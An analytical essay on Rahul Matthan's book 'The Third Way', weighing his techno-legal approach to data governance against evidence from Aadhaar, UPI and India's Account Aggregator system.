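# Rahul Matthan's "The Third Way" and India's approach to data governance

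## The book's argument for a third way

Rahul Matthan's *The Third Way* is about data governance, meaning the rules on who may collect, share and use data, and how those rules are enforced. Matthan, an Indian technology lawyer, uses examples from India to argue that a country can build some of these rules into the shared technology on which its digital services run. He contrasts this with two older approaches, an American one that leaves the rules to technology companies and a European one that sets them out in regulation. Juggernaut published the electronic edition on 16 October 2023 and the paperback on 16 November, and Matthan explained the argument in interviews from November into 2024.

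Digital public infrastructure, or DPI, means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that public bodies and companies build services on. Each system has a protocol, the technical rules a program must follow to exchange messages with other programs on it. Systems are interoperable if they can work together even when different organisations run them. Matthan compares interoperable systems to Lego blocks, which people can stack in ways the maker never planned.

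Most of the book's argument is based on three Indian systems. Aadhaar is a biometric identity system that gives each enrolled resident a unique number. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money instantly between bank accounts through any participating app. Account Aggregators are licensed intermediaries that transmit a person's consent and financial data between institutions. They are the first large use of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), India's design for sharing personal data with the person's consent.

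Matthan is a founding partner of the law firm Trilegal, where he heads the technology practice, and he writes a weekly column for the newspaper Mint. He recalled in *The Third Way*, a podcast by the legal blog Law and Other Things, that he worked on his first draft of a privacy law in 2012. He later assisted the government with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (the DPDP Act) and worked on Aarogya Setu, the state's Covid contact-tracing app. During India's presidency of the G20 he advised the Ministry of Finance on DPI, according to Grand Tamasha's *Governing India's Digital Revolution*. Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023) wrote *What is the DPI Approach?* to give diplomats and negotiators the words to define the idea. Because he took part in the work he describes, he knows why the designers chose as they did, but he also has a stake in the result. He half admitted this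 when he told the journalist Kavitha Iyer, in *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World* (2023), that he might have come across as praising the government's technology without saying loudly enough where it is bad. His defence was that nobody else, including the government, had explained its merits.

### Companies, then regulators

The first way began in the mid-1990s, when people were suing the operators of online forums over things that users had posted. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protected the operators by declaring that they were not the publishers of other people's words. In *Rahul Matthan Seeks the Protocol*, a December 2023 episode of Amit Varma's podcast The Seen and the Unseen, Matthan compares the operator to a bookseller, who can choose whether to stock a book but cannot edit it. He thinks the protection was right for its time,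 since hobbyists ran many of the early forums and would have closed them rather than fight in court. But it fed a broader belief that the internet should have its own rules, and companies ended up writing those rules in their terms of service and privacy policies, some of which now bind more than a billion people.

A company in that position follows its shareholders' interests, and it serves society's long-term interests when the two coincide. Matthan does not blame companies for this. He objects only to their writing all of the rules, and would let them keep writing some.

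Europe's reaction is his second way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took years to negotiate, passed in 2016 and came into force in 2018, and a series of laws on digital markets, digital services and AI followed. Matthan objects that this kind of regulation lags behind technology. In the Mercatus Center's *Rahul Matthan on AI, Privacy, and Digital Public Infrastructure*, an interview with the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, he points out that negotiators had to rewrite much of the EU's AI Act when generative AI arrived halfway through. He also told Iyer that only wealthy firms can afford to comply, so rules aimed at large companies end up protecting them. He gave no figures to support this observation.

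Matthan's scheme starts from broad principles, and he sees GDPR in a similar way. He tells Rajagopalan that it is "largely principle-based law" and blames its fine-grained demands on the guidance and clarifications that regulators added later. Both approaches need detailed rules, and the main disagreement is over whether to put them in guidance for lawyers to read or in code.

### How the third way works

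Matthan calls his alternative techno-legal regulation, a mix of law and code. The legislature sets principles general enough to outlast several generations of technology, and a regulator turns them into a protocol that covers only the bare minimum. UPI's protocol, for example, specifies the messages that debit one bank account and credit another. A company has to follow the protocol to reach the other users. If its software departs from the protocol, its messages fail, so no inspector has to catch the breach afterwards. The company needs no permission for anything it adds beyond that minimum. Matthan's favourite example is the soundbox, a small speaker from the payments firm Paytm that reads out each payment to a busy market trader. When technology changes, the regulator amends the protocol, and the statute can stay the same.

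Much of the argument depends on companies being unable to avoid the protocol, which Matthan says is the case if the protocol provides a valuable service. Exclusion then harms a company because everyone else uses the protocol. This is true of payments in India, but not obviously of social media, where private platforms had gathered users long before any regulator considered a protocol. When the hosts at Law and Other Things asked about platforms such as Facebook, Matthan answered that the three ways overlap, that laws and regulations remain "absolutely necessary", and that the third way is an additional tool. This is a more modest claim than the book's subtitle, *India's Revolutionary Approach to Data Governance*.

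Matthan draws further ideas about governance from the engineering of DPI. One is unbundling, which means taking a process apart before digitising it, whereas most organisations just digitise their existing paperwork. A payment, for example, can be reduced to a pair of messages, which makes the cheque and the clearing agent unnecessary. Matthan thinks lawyers can do something similar with contracts. When code performs an act that a clause once required of a party, the clause can be removed, and the work shifts from negotiating liability to testing whether the software does what its makers promised. However, testing does not settle who pays if the software fails anyway, which is much of what a liability clause is for. Another idea is federated data, in which each organisation keeps the data it collected and others fetch it when they need it. A thief who breaks into one hospital's system then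 gets only that hospital's records.

Matthan also sees a political use for interoperability. A company can check with Aadhaar whether a number and a name match, but it cannot search the database, and every service built on Aadhaar inherits that limit. Matthan reasons that each new layer makes the original values harder to remove, because a government that tore out the foundation would break everything built on it. This is in tension with the promise of quick amendment, since an illiberal regulator could also change a protocol faster than a parliament can change a law. Matthan can keep both claims only if the foundation stays fixed while the upper layers change, and he does tell Varma that a country cannot change its foundational choices later. But that would also make early mistakes in the foundation just as hard to correct.

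### Lessig's "Code" and the place of law

Matthan credits the central idea to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software governs behaviour online much as law does offline, since people cannot do what the code does not permit. Matthan illustrates the point for Varma with the web's protocol, which reserved an error code for pages that require payment. Tiny payments per page never caught on because the banks saw no value in them. He suggests that if the banks had, users might have paid small sums for websites instead of becoming the product. The example is odd for his purpose, because the protocol did provide for payments and the banks' lack of interest prevented them.

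Matthan takes the mechanism from Lessig and adds a claim about who should control it. In *The Third Way*, a Mint column that shares the book's title, he writes that regulators had a chance two decades ago to build democratic values into the code but handed control to private companies. He argues that India's DPI shows regulators how to take back some of that control. The mechanism does not itself make the values democratic, however, and Matthan concedes to Varma that a state with other values can design its protocols to suit them.

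Law keeps a role in Matthan's scheme because engineers can embed a principle only after somebody has stated it, and he wants a legislature to do that. In India the infrastructure came before the law, as he says in the Mercatus Center interview: "Clearly, in India, the chicken came before the egg." In a 2022 analysis, Matthan and Ramann noted that India still had no comprehensive data protection law, twelve years after Aadhaar began. The Supreme Court had recognised a fundamental right to privacy in 2017, but that chiefly bound the state, and Matthan thought private companies still had "a free pass" when he spoke to Rajagopalan. The DPDP Act of 2023 does connect statute and code, because it recognises consent managers, the intermediaries through which people give, review and withdraw consent. By then Account Aggregators were already doing that job in finance. For more than a decade, the designers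 of the systems had picked many of the principles themselves. They may have picked well, but Matthan recommends a different procedure, and India's experience offers little evidence of how well legislators and engineers would carry it out.

### Three ways or four

Shortly before Matthan's book went on sale, the legal scholar Anu Bradford published *Digital Empires*, which also divides the digital world into three. In her account, the market drives policy in the United States, the state drives it in China, and individual rights drive it in Europe. Matthan came across her book only after finishing his own. He agrees with her about the United States and Europe, but his third model is India, and he groups China under the first way.

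Matthan sorts countries by who sets the rules in practice. In China, as in the United States, private companies such as Alibaba built the platforms on which people live their digital lives, and the design of those platforms determines what users can do. For Matthan, the difference is that the Chinese state supervises the companies strictly, while the American state mostly does not. As a result, companies' decisions lean towards national security in China and towards shareholders in the United States, and he thinks neither is best for society as a whole.

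Rajagopalan told Matthan he should have called the book "The Fourth Way". She distinguishes countries by whether companies need permission before they act and whether they can expect forgiveness afterwards. An American company acts first and asks forgiveness later, while a European one needs permission before it starts. In China a company may not need permission, but it can expect no forgiveness. She sees India as a mixture, where anyone already on the system can build freely but needs permission to join it. Only licensed banks, for example, can take part in certain transactions. Matthan replied that a protocol leaves nothing to forgive, because a forbidden transaction never goes through. He good-humouredly conceded the point about the number, saying "Maybe I'm overfitting just because I like three", using the statistical term for seeing a pattern that the data do not support.

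The count matters mainly because it leaves out an uncomfortable comparison between India and China. If the models are sorted by who controls the infrastructure, instead of where the rules sit, the two countries are alike in that the state helps design it, unlike in the United States. Matthan answers that Indian regulators help design the protocols and then leave companies alone, which is a real difference. But he has not always described China the same way. He told Iyer that regulators should stay out of "actually providing the service", and gave China as the example of regulators who do not. That is hard to reconcile with a China that leaves the governing to Alibaba. Rajagopalan's four shades seem the safer classification, if only because they still take into account who controls the infrastructure.

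### The zone of mischief

Matthan himself worries, in a January 2024 Mint column, that software enforces a rule exactly, every time, even when everyone involved would rather it did not. Ordinary law allows some leeway. A driver who runs a red light on the way to a hospital can expect a policeman to understand, and few drivers get a ticket for going slightly over the limit. The technology to prevent speeding exists, and fleet managers already fit limiters to their lorries, but regulators still let carmakers sell cars that can travel well above any legal speed.

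Matthan calls the gap between what the law permits and what a machine can do the "zone of mischief", and he wants to keep it for the sake of innovation. People who push at a limit find out whether it still makes sense. If better brakes have made higher speeds safe, regulators learn this because some cars can exceed the speed limit, and they would lose that evidence if the limit were perfectly enforced.

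The problem is more serious than he acknowledges. He had told Rajagopalan that protocols are binary and do not allow "shades of gray", and he had counted that in their favour, since a company that cannot break a rule needs no policing. Now he asks the designers of binary systems to leave people some leeway, but the column does not explain how they would do it. The hospital example also applies to people with a good claim whom the system turns away, such as a villager whose fingerprint fails to match at a ration shop. A person with the authority to override the machine would help that villager in a way that experimentation above the protocol cannot, but a self-enforcing rule leaves no role for such a person.

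### How far India can serve as the example

Matthan described the third way to Iyer as "a philosophy of governance" and said that it is "not exemplified in the ideal way anywhere in the world". He told the Law and Other Things hosts that India's systems are the start, or initial design, of such an infrastructure. These statements are sensible, but they create a problem for a book that argues from India, because they make it easy to credit each Indian success to the theory and blame each failure on imperfect execution.

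The book's examples support a narrower claim than its full argument. If Aadhaar's designers left out a search function, then engineers can put a privacy rule into code at the scale of a billion people, whatever else went wrong with Aadhaar. This does not show that the full cycle works, from principle to protocol to private innovation and back to an updated protocol. Evidence for that would be a regulator revising a protocol well under pressure, more than once. Matthan seems to recognize that this is the weakest part of his case, since he names the updating of protocols as one of his deepest worries.

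### Reception

The book has drawn more interviews than reviews. None of Business Standard, The Hindu, Financial Express, Deccan Herald, The Telegraph and The Tribune appears to have published a full review. On Goodreads, it has seventeen ratings, none below three stars, and one written review, which praises the book in general terms.

Many of the events and outlets that discussed the book had ties to Matthan or to the systems he describes. Carnegie India's *2023 Global Technology Summit*, which India's foreign ministry co-hosted, held a session on the book on 5 December 2023. One of the speakers was Nandan Nilekani, founding chairman of the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar. Grand Tamasha, a Carnegie Endowment podcast, opened its new season with Matthan in January 2024 and called the book important. Takshashila Dispatch's *The Third Way* includes a podcast from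 an institution where he has been a fellow. The book's framing has also appeared in general commentary. Policy Circle's *The third way* makes the same distinction between GDPR, American laissez-faire and Indian rules written into code.

The best criticism came from hosts who liked the book. Varma had resisted Aadhaar for years because the state in effect forced it on people, and he still objects to that, but Matthan persuaded him that its design protects privacy better than he had thought. Varma was still bothered that the whole system comes from the centre, because a state that builds the infrastructure itself may prevent better systems from emerging. He cited X.25, a government-backed networking standard that lost to TCP/IP, which he credited to academics and hobbyists. However, the US Defense Department paid for the early work on TCP/IP. Matthan replied that somebody has to put out the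 first version by fiat, and that the argument about openness belongs to the second version.

Varma also borrowed a point from Suyash Rai, a fellow at Carnegie India, that 35% of Indians who said they had a bank account had never used it, by far the highest share in the world. Matthan answered that the total balance in the new accounts had kept growing, so people must be using them somehow. The total has grown, but that doesn't show how many accounts are still unused. The two men were still debating the point privately at the time. A year later, Rai (2024) called for more attention to market forces and users' needs.

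*Aadhaar's Orwellian threat*, a 2018 Business Standard review of Matthan's previous book, *Privacy 3.0*, reads strangely beside the new book. It treats Aadhaar as the main focus of *Privacy 3.0* and reports Matthan's fear that the state could use it to profile anyone, though he accepted that a country paying subsidies to millions needs some universal identity. Five years later, Matthan told Varma that a despotic government could hardly have come up with a less convenient design.

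## Aadhaar, the identity system

Matthan says that Aadhaar would disappoint a despot because of how it checks identity. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) keeps a central database with each person's name, date of birth, gender, address, photograph, fingerprints and iris scans, and gives each person a random twelve-digit number. In *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look*, the computer scientist Subhashis Banerjee (2026) says the database covers 1.4 billion people.

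At a ration shop, for example, a customer gives her number and presses a finger to a scanner. The shop's device sends both to the central database, where software compares the print with the one stored under that number and returns a yes or a no. A one-time code sent to her phone can replace the fingerprint, and a service that only needs to confirm her name can send that instead. *The design of digital financial infrastructure* (D'Silva, Filková and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), notes that the reply contains nothing else about her and that Aadhaar does not record where or why the check took place. In 2019, services made about 900 million checks a month.

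A shop can check whether a customer matches an Aadhaar number, but it cannot search the system to find out whose fingerprint it has or who else lives on her street. Matthan told Iyer that vendors who build such systems for governments like search because it is quick to build, though a search also turns up people nobody was looking for. India's designers left search out, and this is Matthan's main example of a value built into code.

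### eKYC and private access

The yes-or-no rule has had a large exception since 2012. Banks and phone companies must verify new customers, a process called "know your customer", and can do so through Aadhaar's electronic version, eKYC. The customer uses her fingerprint to authorise UIDAI to send the company her personal details and photograph. By 2019 companies had made 8 billion eKYC requests. D'Silva and colleagues cite an estimate that eKYC could cut a bank's cost of checking a customer from $15 to about seven cents, which explains its popularity.

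A company using eKYC cannot browse the central database, because it needs the customer's number and her consent. But it then has its own copy of her details, which it can search freely. Matthan's claim that every service inherits Aadhaar's limits therefore holds for the central database but not for the records companies have after using eKYC.

Agents of the phone company Airtel found another gap. Banerjee recounts that they took customers' fingerprints to issue SIM cards and used the same verification to open bank accounts the customers had not requested. The government pays subsidies into whichever account is currently linked to a person's Aadhaar number, so about 1.9 billion rupees of cooking-gas subsidies went into more than three million of these accounts. UIDAI suspended Airtel's licence to run Aadhaar checks in December 2017, and regulators fined its payments bank. Every check had followed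 the protocol, but the software confirmed only who the customer was and did not limit the use of that confirmation to what she had agreed to. Officials had to catch the abuse afterwards, and Matthan hopes protocols will make such enforcement unnecessary.

Banerjee's remedy is also a rule written in code. Each organisation would receive a different token instead of the Aadhaar number, valid for only one purpose, so a token for a SIM card could not be used to open a bank account. He and two colleagues proposed this years before UIDAI added an optional "virtual ID", a temporary number that stands in for the permanent one. The Airtel case therefore counts against Aadhaar's design more than against the idea of techno-legal regulation. It also shows the drawback of a foundational system that is hard to change, now that banks, phone companies and tax offices all hold the same permanent number.

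Law, rather than code, has determined which companies may use Aadhaar. In September 2018 the Supreme Court narrowed access, finding the section of the Aadhaar Act that let private companies authenticate people "susceptible to misuse", according to ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025). On 31 January 2025 the government amended its rules so that companies could apply for access again. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025) lists e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health among the intended services. Matthan partly anticipated this when he told Iyer that anyone could technically run an authentication and that government permission was "a completely separate issue".

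### Breaches and the shared number

Matthan relies on federated data to limit the damage of a breach, but he told Iyer that the central Aadhaar database is the one exception to this design in India's digital public infrastructure. In the Mercatus Center interview, he described UIDAI to Rajagopalan as "highly centralized". Rajagopalan replied that the known leaks had not come from UIDAI's servers.

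The distinction matters because people can't change a stolen fingerprint as they can a stolen password, but it is less reassuring than it seems. Banerjee recounts that in January 2018 reporters used a messaging app to buy ten minutes of access to an online portal for very little money. The portal returned the name, address, photograph and phone number linked to any of roughly a billion Aadhaar numbers. UIDAI called the story "misreporting". The portal gave out no fingerprints, and nobody had to break into the core database, but much of the personal information in it was for sale.

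The vaccination data leak of 2023 involved data from CoWIN, the government's Covid vaccination platform, and not Aadhaar's biometrics. That June, a bot on the messaging app Telegram gave out details that people had supplied to CoWIN, including the numbers of their identity documents. The health ministry denied that anyone had breached CoWIN directly. The leak is still awkward for Matthan, because CoWIN was evidently another large central store of data. The national platform coordinated more than 2.2 billion vaccine doses, according to *The Quiet Violence of Surveillance Developmentalism* (Dash, 2025).

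Federation has a deeper weakness when all the separate databases use the same number. Banerjee points out that any two organisations that hold a person's Aadhaar number can match their records without accessing UIDAI's database. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud called this "a bridge across data silos" in his 2018 dissent from the Supreme Court's decision to uphold Aadhaar. Governments have their own reasons to link databases. In November 2026 the Delhi government approved Aadhaar authentication for a citizen database (Hindustan Times, *Delhi govt notifies Aadhaar authentication for Unified Data Platform*, 2026).

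Matthan answers that organisations must "vault" Aadhaar numbers (store them securely) and that UIDAI now enforces this more strictly. He told Rajagopalan about a hotel that asked him for any other document because it did not want the trouble of vaulting his number. That is encouraging, but vaulting is a conventional legal duty enforced by a regulator, much like the European rules he criticises.

### Exclusion from welfare

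The best evidence on whom Aadhaar shuts out comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India that began to require a fingerprint match for subsidised grain. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) combined a randomised experiment on this requirement with a natural experiment on a later reform called reconciliation, in which the state used the log of authenticated sales to decide how much grain to send each shop. The fingerprint requirement alone caused beneficiaries more trouble and did not reduce corruption. Reconciliation did reduce corruption, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms.

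The development economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues Khera and Somanchi disputed the more hopeful half of this in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* (2020). They objected that reconciliation collapsed within weeks, partly for reasons other than opposition from corrupt people, so the study had no convincing evidence of a lasting fall in theft. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar replied under the same title that their critics accepted most of the findings. Neither side denies the losses, but Drèze and his colleagues seem right about the gains, since a few weeks of reconciliation cannot show what a permanent version would do.

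Between 2016 and 2018 Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards that it said belonged to "ghosts", people who did not exist. A survey by the same research team found that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households, The Wire reported. This casts doubt on the savings that the government credits to Aadhaar, because deleting a card saves money whether or not its holder exists. Reetika Khera, one of Drèze's co-authors, also found that one widely quoted figure was based on confusing the total value of payments made through the system with the fraud it had prevented. A randomised trial covering about 19 million people in Andhra Pradesh found that biometric smartcards reduced delays and theft in welfare programmes, though Banerjee notes that the smartcard programme began three years before Aadhaar and ran on a separate database.

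Matthan does not deny that some people have been excluded. He told Iyer that many of the early cases involved people who had only just enrolled, had not yet enrolled, or had not linked their number to the ration system. With 1.37 billion people enrolled by 2023, he expected that problem to shrink towards zero. When fingerprints fail, he said, the system also allows one-time codes, QR codes and face matching. He added that nobody had counted the people who now receive rations because of Aadhaar in places where village elders used to collect the grain and keep it. He said critics should show that the failures outnumber the benefits.

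Later evidence weakens the first part of this reply. At an April 2026 meeting in Ranchi, recorded in LibTech India's *Aadhaar, Digital Rights and Welfare Delivery* (2026), Drèze presented ten cases from one block of Jharkhand, each showing a different way Aadhaar can fail. Many involved people who were already enrolled. Their pensions or ration cards had stopped because their Aadhaar details didn't match a voter card or bank record, or because the system had given them 1 January as a birthday. Field workers from Andhra Pradesh described a woman who lost her card for the public jobs scheme and eventually learned that Aadhaar had her gender wrong. These cases don't establish how common such failures are, but they show that enrolling everyone would not end them.

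Niraj Kumar, UIDAI's regional director, told the same meeting that he had travelled from Ranchi to Delhi and back without using cash or paper documents. He blamed many of the problems on people's ignorance of the procedures, but conceded that linking older entitlements to Aadhaar creates barriers. Drèze replied that Aadhaar works seamlessly for some people but becomes a matter of life and death for most.

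Other means of authentication help if officials offer them as alternatives. One-time codes need a working phone linked to the number, and participants in Ranchi described migrants whose families share one phone and husbands who withhold the codes from wives they have separated from. But in July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development made face matching compulsory for pregnant women, new mothers and children who collect take-home rations, according to I-CONnect's *Automating Exclusion*, and about 77% had completed the verification by August. Rizwan (2026), in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, describes a health worker who spent ten minutes dealing with a woman's headscarf, her sweat and the light before the phone accepted her face.

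By the end of 2025, 52.7% of eligible people had received these rations, according to government data cited by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The figure does not measure how many of the rest missed out because of face matching. The same report quotes a worker whose superiors told her to strike at least four children off her rolls after their mothers' scans failed. She kept feeding them from what she had. Self-enforcing rules remove this kind of discretion, which she could exercise only by ignoring the app.

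Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* gives a 6.5% failure rate for authentication and notes that no one systematically tracks what happens to people who then fall back on manual procedures, so nobody knows how often those procedures work. Many people succeed on a second try, so the failure rate does not show how many lose their rations. The government could collect the missing numbers, but without them the comparison Matthan asks for is impossible.

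In late 2026 the government began to move away from using Aadhaar in welfare. A social justice ministry notification of 14 October lets people receive scheme benefits without it, according to Patrika News' *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026). On 30 October a union minister, Rajiv Ranjan Singh, went further and said that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes. His plan to use voter cards instead may still exclude people from welfare. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) reports that a revision of the electoral rolls has already removed about 130 million names, many of them belonging to Muslims, women and poor people.

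### The 47-year estimate

On the benefits, Matthan cites a BIS estimate that India raised the share of adults with a bank account to 80% in nine years, which would otherwise have taken 47.

D'Silva and colleagues used 2011 data from 121 countries to fit a line relating income per head to the share of adults with an account. On that line, the share rises from 30% at $5,000 a head to almost 80% at $20,000. They estimated India's share in 2008 at 27%, assumed that India would move along the line, and applied the growth forecasts of the time. On those assumptions, India would have taken 47 years, until 2055, to reach 80%. Surveys found that it reached 80% in 2017.

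The calculation compares India with a hypothetical India that relied on economic growth alone, so the difference includes the effects of everything else that happened in those years. One of those things was Jan Dhan, a government drive launched in 2014 that had opened almost 380 million basic bank accounts by December 2019. According to the Atlantic Council, two-thirds of India's new accounts were for receiving government transfers, mainly through Jan Dhan. Aadhaar surely made the drive cheaper, because eKYC cut the cost of signing people up, but the estimate cannot separate Aadhaar's effect from Jan Dhan's. It also uses differences between countries in a single year to predict how one country will change over time, and it includes unused accounts.

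The paper calls the number "one rough estimate", and according to its acknowledgements, its substance came out of a conversation in Nandan Nilekani's office. The World Bank repeated the figure in a 2023 document for the G20 but cautioned that other policies "were critical" too, as quoted in Bureaucrats India's *World Bank's big thumbs up to India's Digital Public Infrastructure*. India's rise of 45 percentage points between 2011 and 2017 was still the largest of any country in the sample. Isolating Aadhaar's share would require comparing similar places that adopted it at different times.

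### The state that holds the database

The missing search function restrains the services that send requests to Aadhaar, but UIDAI has to search the database in order to run it. Matthan explains that India collected biometrics chiefly to stop people from enrolling twice, which requires comparing each new person with everyone already enrolled. Banerjee puts the total at roughly 10¹⁸ comparisons for 1.4 billion people. UIDAI can therefore identify a person from a fingerprint, and the interface it has chosen to offer outsiders keeps them from doing the same. If a government wanted to use this capability for policing, the obstacle would be legal or political.

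The journalist Rahul Bhatia thinks that security was part of the idea from the start. In *Rahul Bhatia on Aadhaar, the RSS and India's democratic unravelling* (*Himal*, 2025), he says that around 2000 the home minister, L.K. Advani, commissioned a plan for a national identity system, and that officials in the meetings kept asking how it would help them find "infiltrators". One participant told him how they meant to win over the public: "The carrot is welfare". Bhatia admits that he cannot prove Aadhaar grew out of this plan, although people who worked on it see a close resemblance. His evidence about later practice is more convincing. He says that while UIDAI officials were assuring critics that Aadhaar was voluntary, they were encouraging states to build "State Resident Data Hubs", which gave a state government an all-round view of each resident.

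Dash's objection applies even if everyone involved means well. He calls the Indian model "surveillance developmentalism", a form of government that makes people visible to the state in order to serve them, and then makes their rights depend on a successful scan. He grants that the systems have widened access to banking and health care, but he worries that people lose the chance to argue with a clerk, and with it some practical experience of holding the state to account. He may be too kind to the clerks, many of whom took bribes or turned people away, but people who are refused do need someone to appeal to.

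The main limits on the state have come from the courts. In the *Puttaswamy* judgment of August 2017, the Supreme Court recognised the right to privacy and set a test under which an intrusion by the state needs a basis in law, a legitimate aim and means proportionate to that aim. A year later the court applied this reasoning to Aadhaar and upheld most of it by four votes to one, with Chandrachud finding the whole Act unconstitutional. The DPDP Act, which Parliament passed in 2023, requires consent and limits the purposes for which organisations may use data, but Dash notes that it gives the state broad exemptions on grounds such as sovereignty, national interest and public order. This is a serious problem for Matthan, because his scheme requires the legislature to state principles, and the legislature excused the state from many of those it stated.

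Matthan answers that officials have changed. He told Rajagopalan that people in government departments now sometimes ask him, "does this meet the Puttaswamy test?", and he told Iyer that the government would not have approved Aarogya Setu, the contact-tracing app, without privacy protections in its design. He rightly calls this evidence "anecdotal", though he has firsthand knowledge that most critics lack. Even if we accept it, it describes the good habits of some officials, which their successors may not share. He also urges outsiders to "hold the government's feet to the fire". This is sensible advice, but it relies on public pressure, whereas in his theory the constraint was supposed to be built into the code.

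## UPI and Account Aggregators: payments and data sharing

UPI is a better example for Matthan than Aadhaar because its protocol does most of what he thinks a protocol should do. Suppose a customer owes a vegetable seller 200 rupees. He opens a UPI app, scans the QR code on her cart, and enters the amount and his PIN. The code contains her payment address, which looks like an email address and is used in place of her account number.

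The app sends the request through its sponsor bank to the central switch of the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), the bank-owned non-profit company that operates UPI. *UPI 102*, a guide from the financial software firm Setu, describes the next steps. NPCI asks the bank that issued the seller's address which account it refers to. The customer's bank then checks his PIN, balance and daily limit, takes 200 rupees from his account and reports back to NPCI, which tells the seller's bank to add 200 rupees to the seller's account.

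At this point the two banks have not yet paid each other. NPCI calculates what each bank owes and is owed across all its UPI payments, then moves only the net amount between the banks' accounts at the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, according to NPCI's *UPI Settlement Process*. The app never holds the money, so Google can offer a UPI app without being a bank.

### The soundbox and the QR code

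Paytm's soundbox reads the last message in this sequence, the confirmation, aloud in the trader's own language. Paytm could add this feature without asking anyone's permission, and a regulator probably would not have thought of it.

The common QR code took regulation as well as innovation. Matthan recalls in the Mercatus Center interview that Google Pay and PhonePe once had separate codes, so a customer with one app could not pay a shop that displayed the other's code. Now one code works with every app, which he calls a "great unifying innovation". In October 2020 the RBI barred payment companies from launching new proprietary codes and gave them until March 2022 to replace the old ones. Companies had good reasons to invent the soundbox but few to give up codes that tied shops to them. Matthan's scheme needs a regulator who can tell these situations apart, as the RBI did here. The work may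 be unfinished, since *The case for network-level interoperability of QR codes in India’s digital payments* argues that codes should also work across rival payment networks.

### Two apps and a postponed cap

UPI handled 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees in November 2026, according to IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). That is about twice the monthly number Matthan gave Rajagopalan. *The organisation of digital payments in India* (Cornelli, Frost and colleagues, 2024) attributes the growth to an open design that many outside apps can use and to UPI being free for users. Most of the payments are small. In the first half of 2026, UPI carried 86.7% of India's payments by number but only 9.6% by value, according to RBI figures in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026).

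Two apps start most of these payments. In October 2026 PhonePe had 45.1% of the volume and Google Pay 31.9%, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Matthan is relaxed about this because if a payment fails on Google Pay he immediately tries PhonePe, so both companies work hard to stay online. An analysis from SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance, contrasts India with China and Kenya, where closed private systems drove the growth of digital payments. In India a customer who leaves PhonePe keeps his bank account and can still pay everyone he paid before. But the same analysis notes that the big companies start with more users and have more money for advertising, advantages that a protocol does not remove.

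NPCI announced in November 2020 that no app should handle more than 30% of UPI's volume, measured over the previous three months. An app that reached the limit would have to stop signing up new users, though existing users could keep using it. NPCI first gave the large apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024, and then to 31 December 2026. Business Standard's sources expect a third extension, though NPCI had made no decision by 30 November.

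The hold-up is partly about money. Merchants pay no fee on ordinary UPI payments, and a fee would give smaller apps some income to spend on finding customers. Hindustan Times' *UPI volumes will largely remain intact despite new MDR rollout* (2026) reported that a charge on some merchant payments above 2,000 rupees would start on 15 October, but the charge had not begun by the end of November. Who pays to run these systems more broadly is also unsettled. Kunal Walia of the consultancy Dalberg raised this question in Webindia123's *Sustainable funding models needed to support India's digital public infrastructure* (2026), pointing out that philanthropy and government had largely funded the early development.

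PhonePe's chief executive, Sameer Nigam, thinks the concern about market share is misplaced, because 450 million people use UPI and another 600 million have yet to join. The two leading apps' combined share fell from 85.1% to 77% in two years without a cap in force, which gives his view some support. But PhonePe is still 15 percentage points over the limit, and at the rate its share has recently fallen, it would take more than a decade to comply.

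The cap is a difficult case for the theory that rules written into code enforce themselves. Every UPI payment goes through NPCI's switch, so NPCI has the data it needs to enforce the cap, but it has twice chosen to wait. During the same years it did enforce a limit on a newcomer, WhatsApp, which could at first offer UPI to only 20 million users. NPCI removed the last of its restrictions on WhatsApp at the end of 2024. Code can make a rule hard to break, but somebody must be willing to put the rule into the code even when it hurts a large company.

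### A loan through an Account Aggregator

Suppose the vegetable seller now wants a loan for a second cart, and the lender asks for six months of her bank records. She could share them through an Account Aggregator instead of handing over printed statements, which the lender would have to check for forgery and could keep for as long as it liked.

1. The lender sends its request to the aggregator, which shows her who is asking, what they want and why.
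2. She chooses the account and approves. The aggregator records her approval in a small, digitally signed file that software can read. It states the purpose, the records covered, how often the lender may fetch them and when the permission expires.
3. Her bank checks the file and encrypts the records so that only the lender can open them. They pass through the aggregator, which cannot read them.
4. If she later withdraws her consent through the aggregator, the bank stops answering the lender's requests.

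The Account Aggregator system puts DEPA into practice. Its main idea is to separate managing consent from handling data, so that the company managing a person's permissions has no use for the records. The system has no equivalent of NPCI's switch. Matthan told Rajagopalan that about seven aggregators were operating in early 2024, with no central one above them.

The signed file is probably the neatest example of techno-legal regulation in India. Lawyers have long held that data collected for one purpose should not be used for another, and the file records the purpose in a field that a bank's computer can check before it releases any data. But the check covers only the transfer. Once the lender has opened the records, the protocol can't stop it from using them to sell the borrower insurance, and withdrawing consent does not delete the lender's copy. Companies that use Aadhaar's eKYC similarly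 end up with copies of their customers' data.

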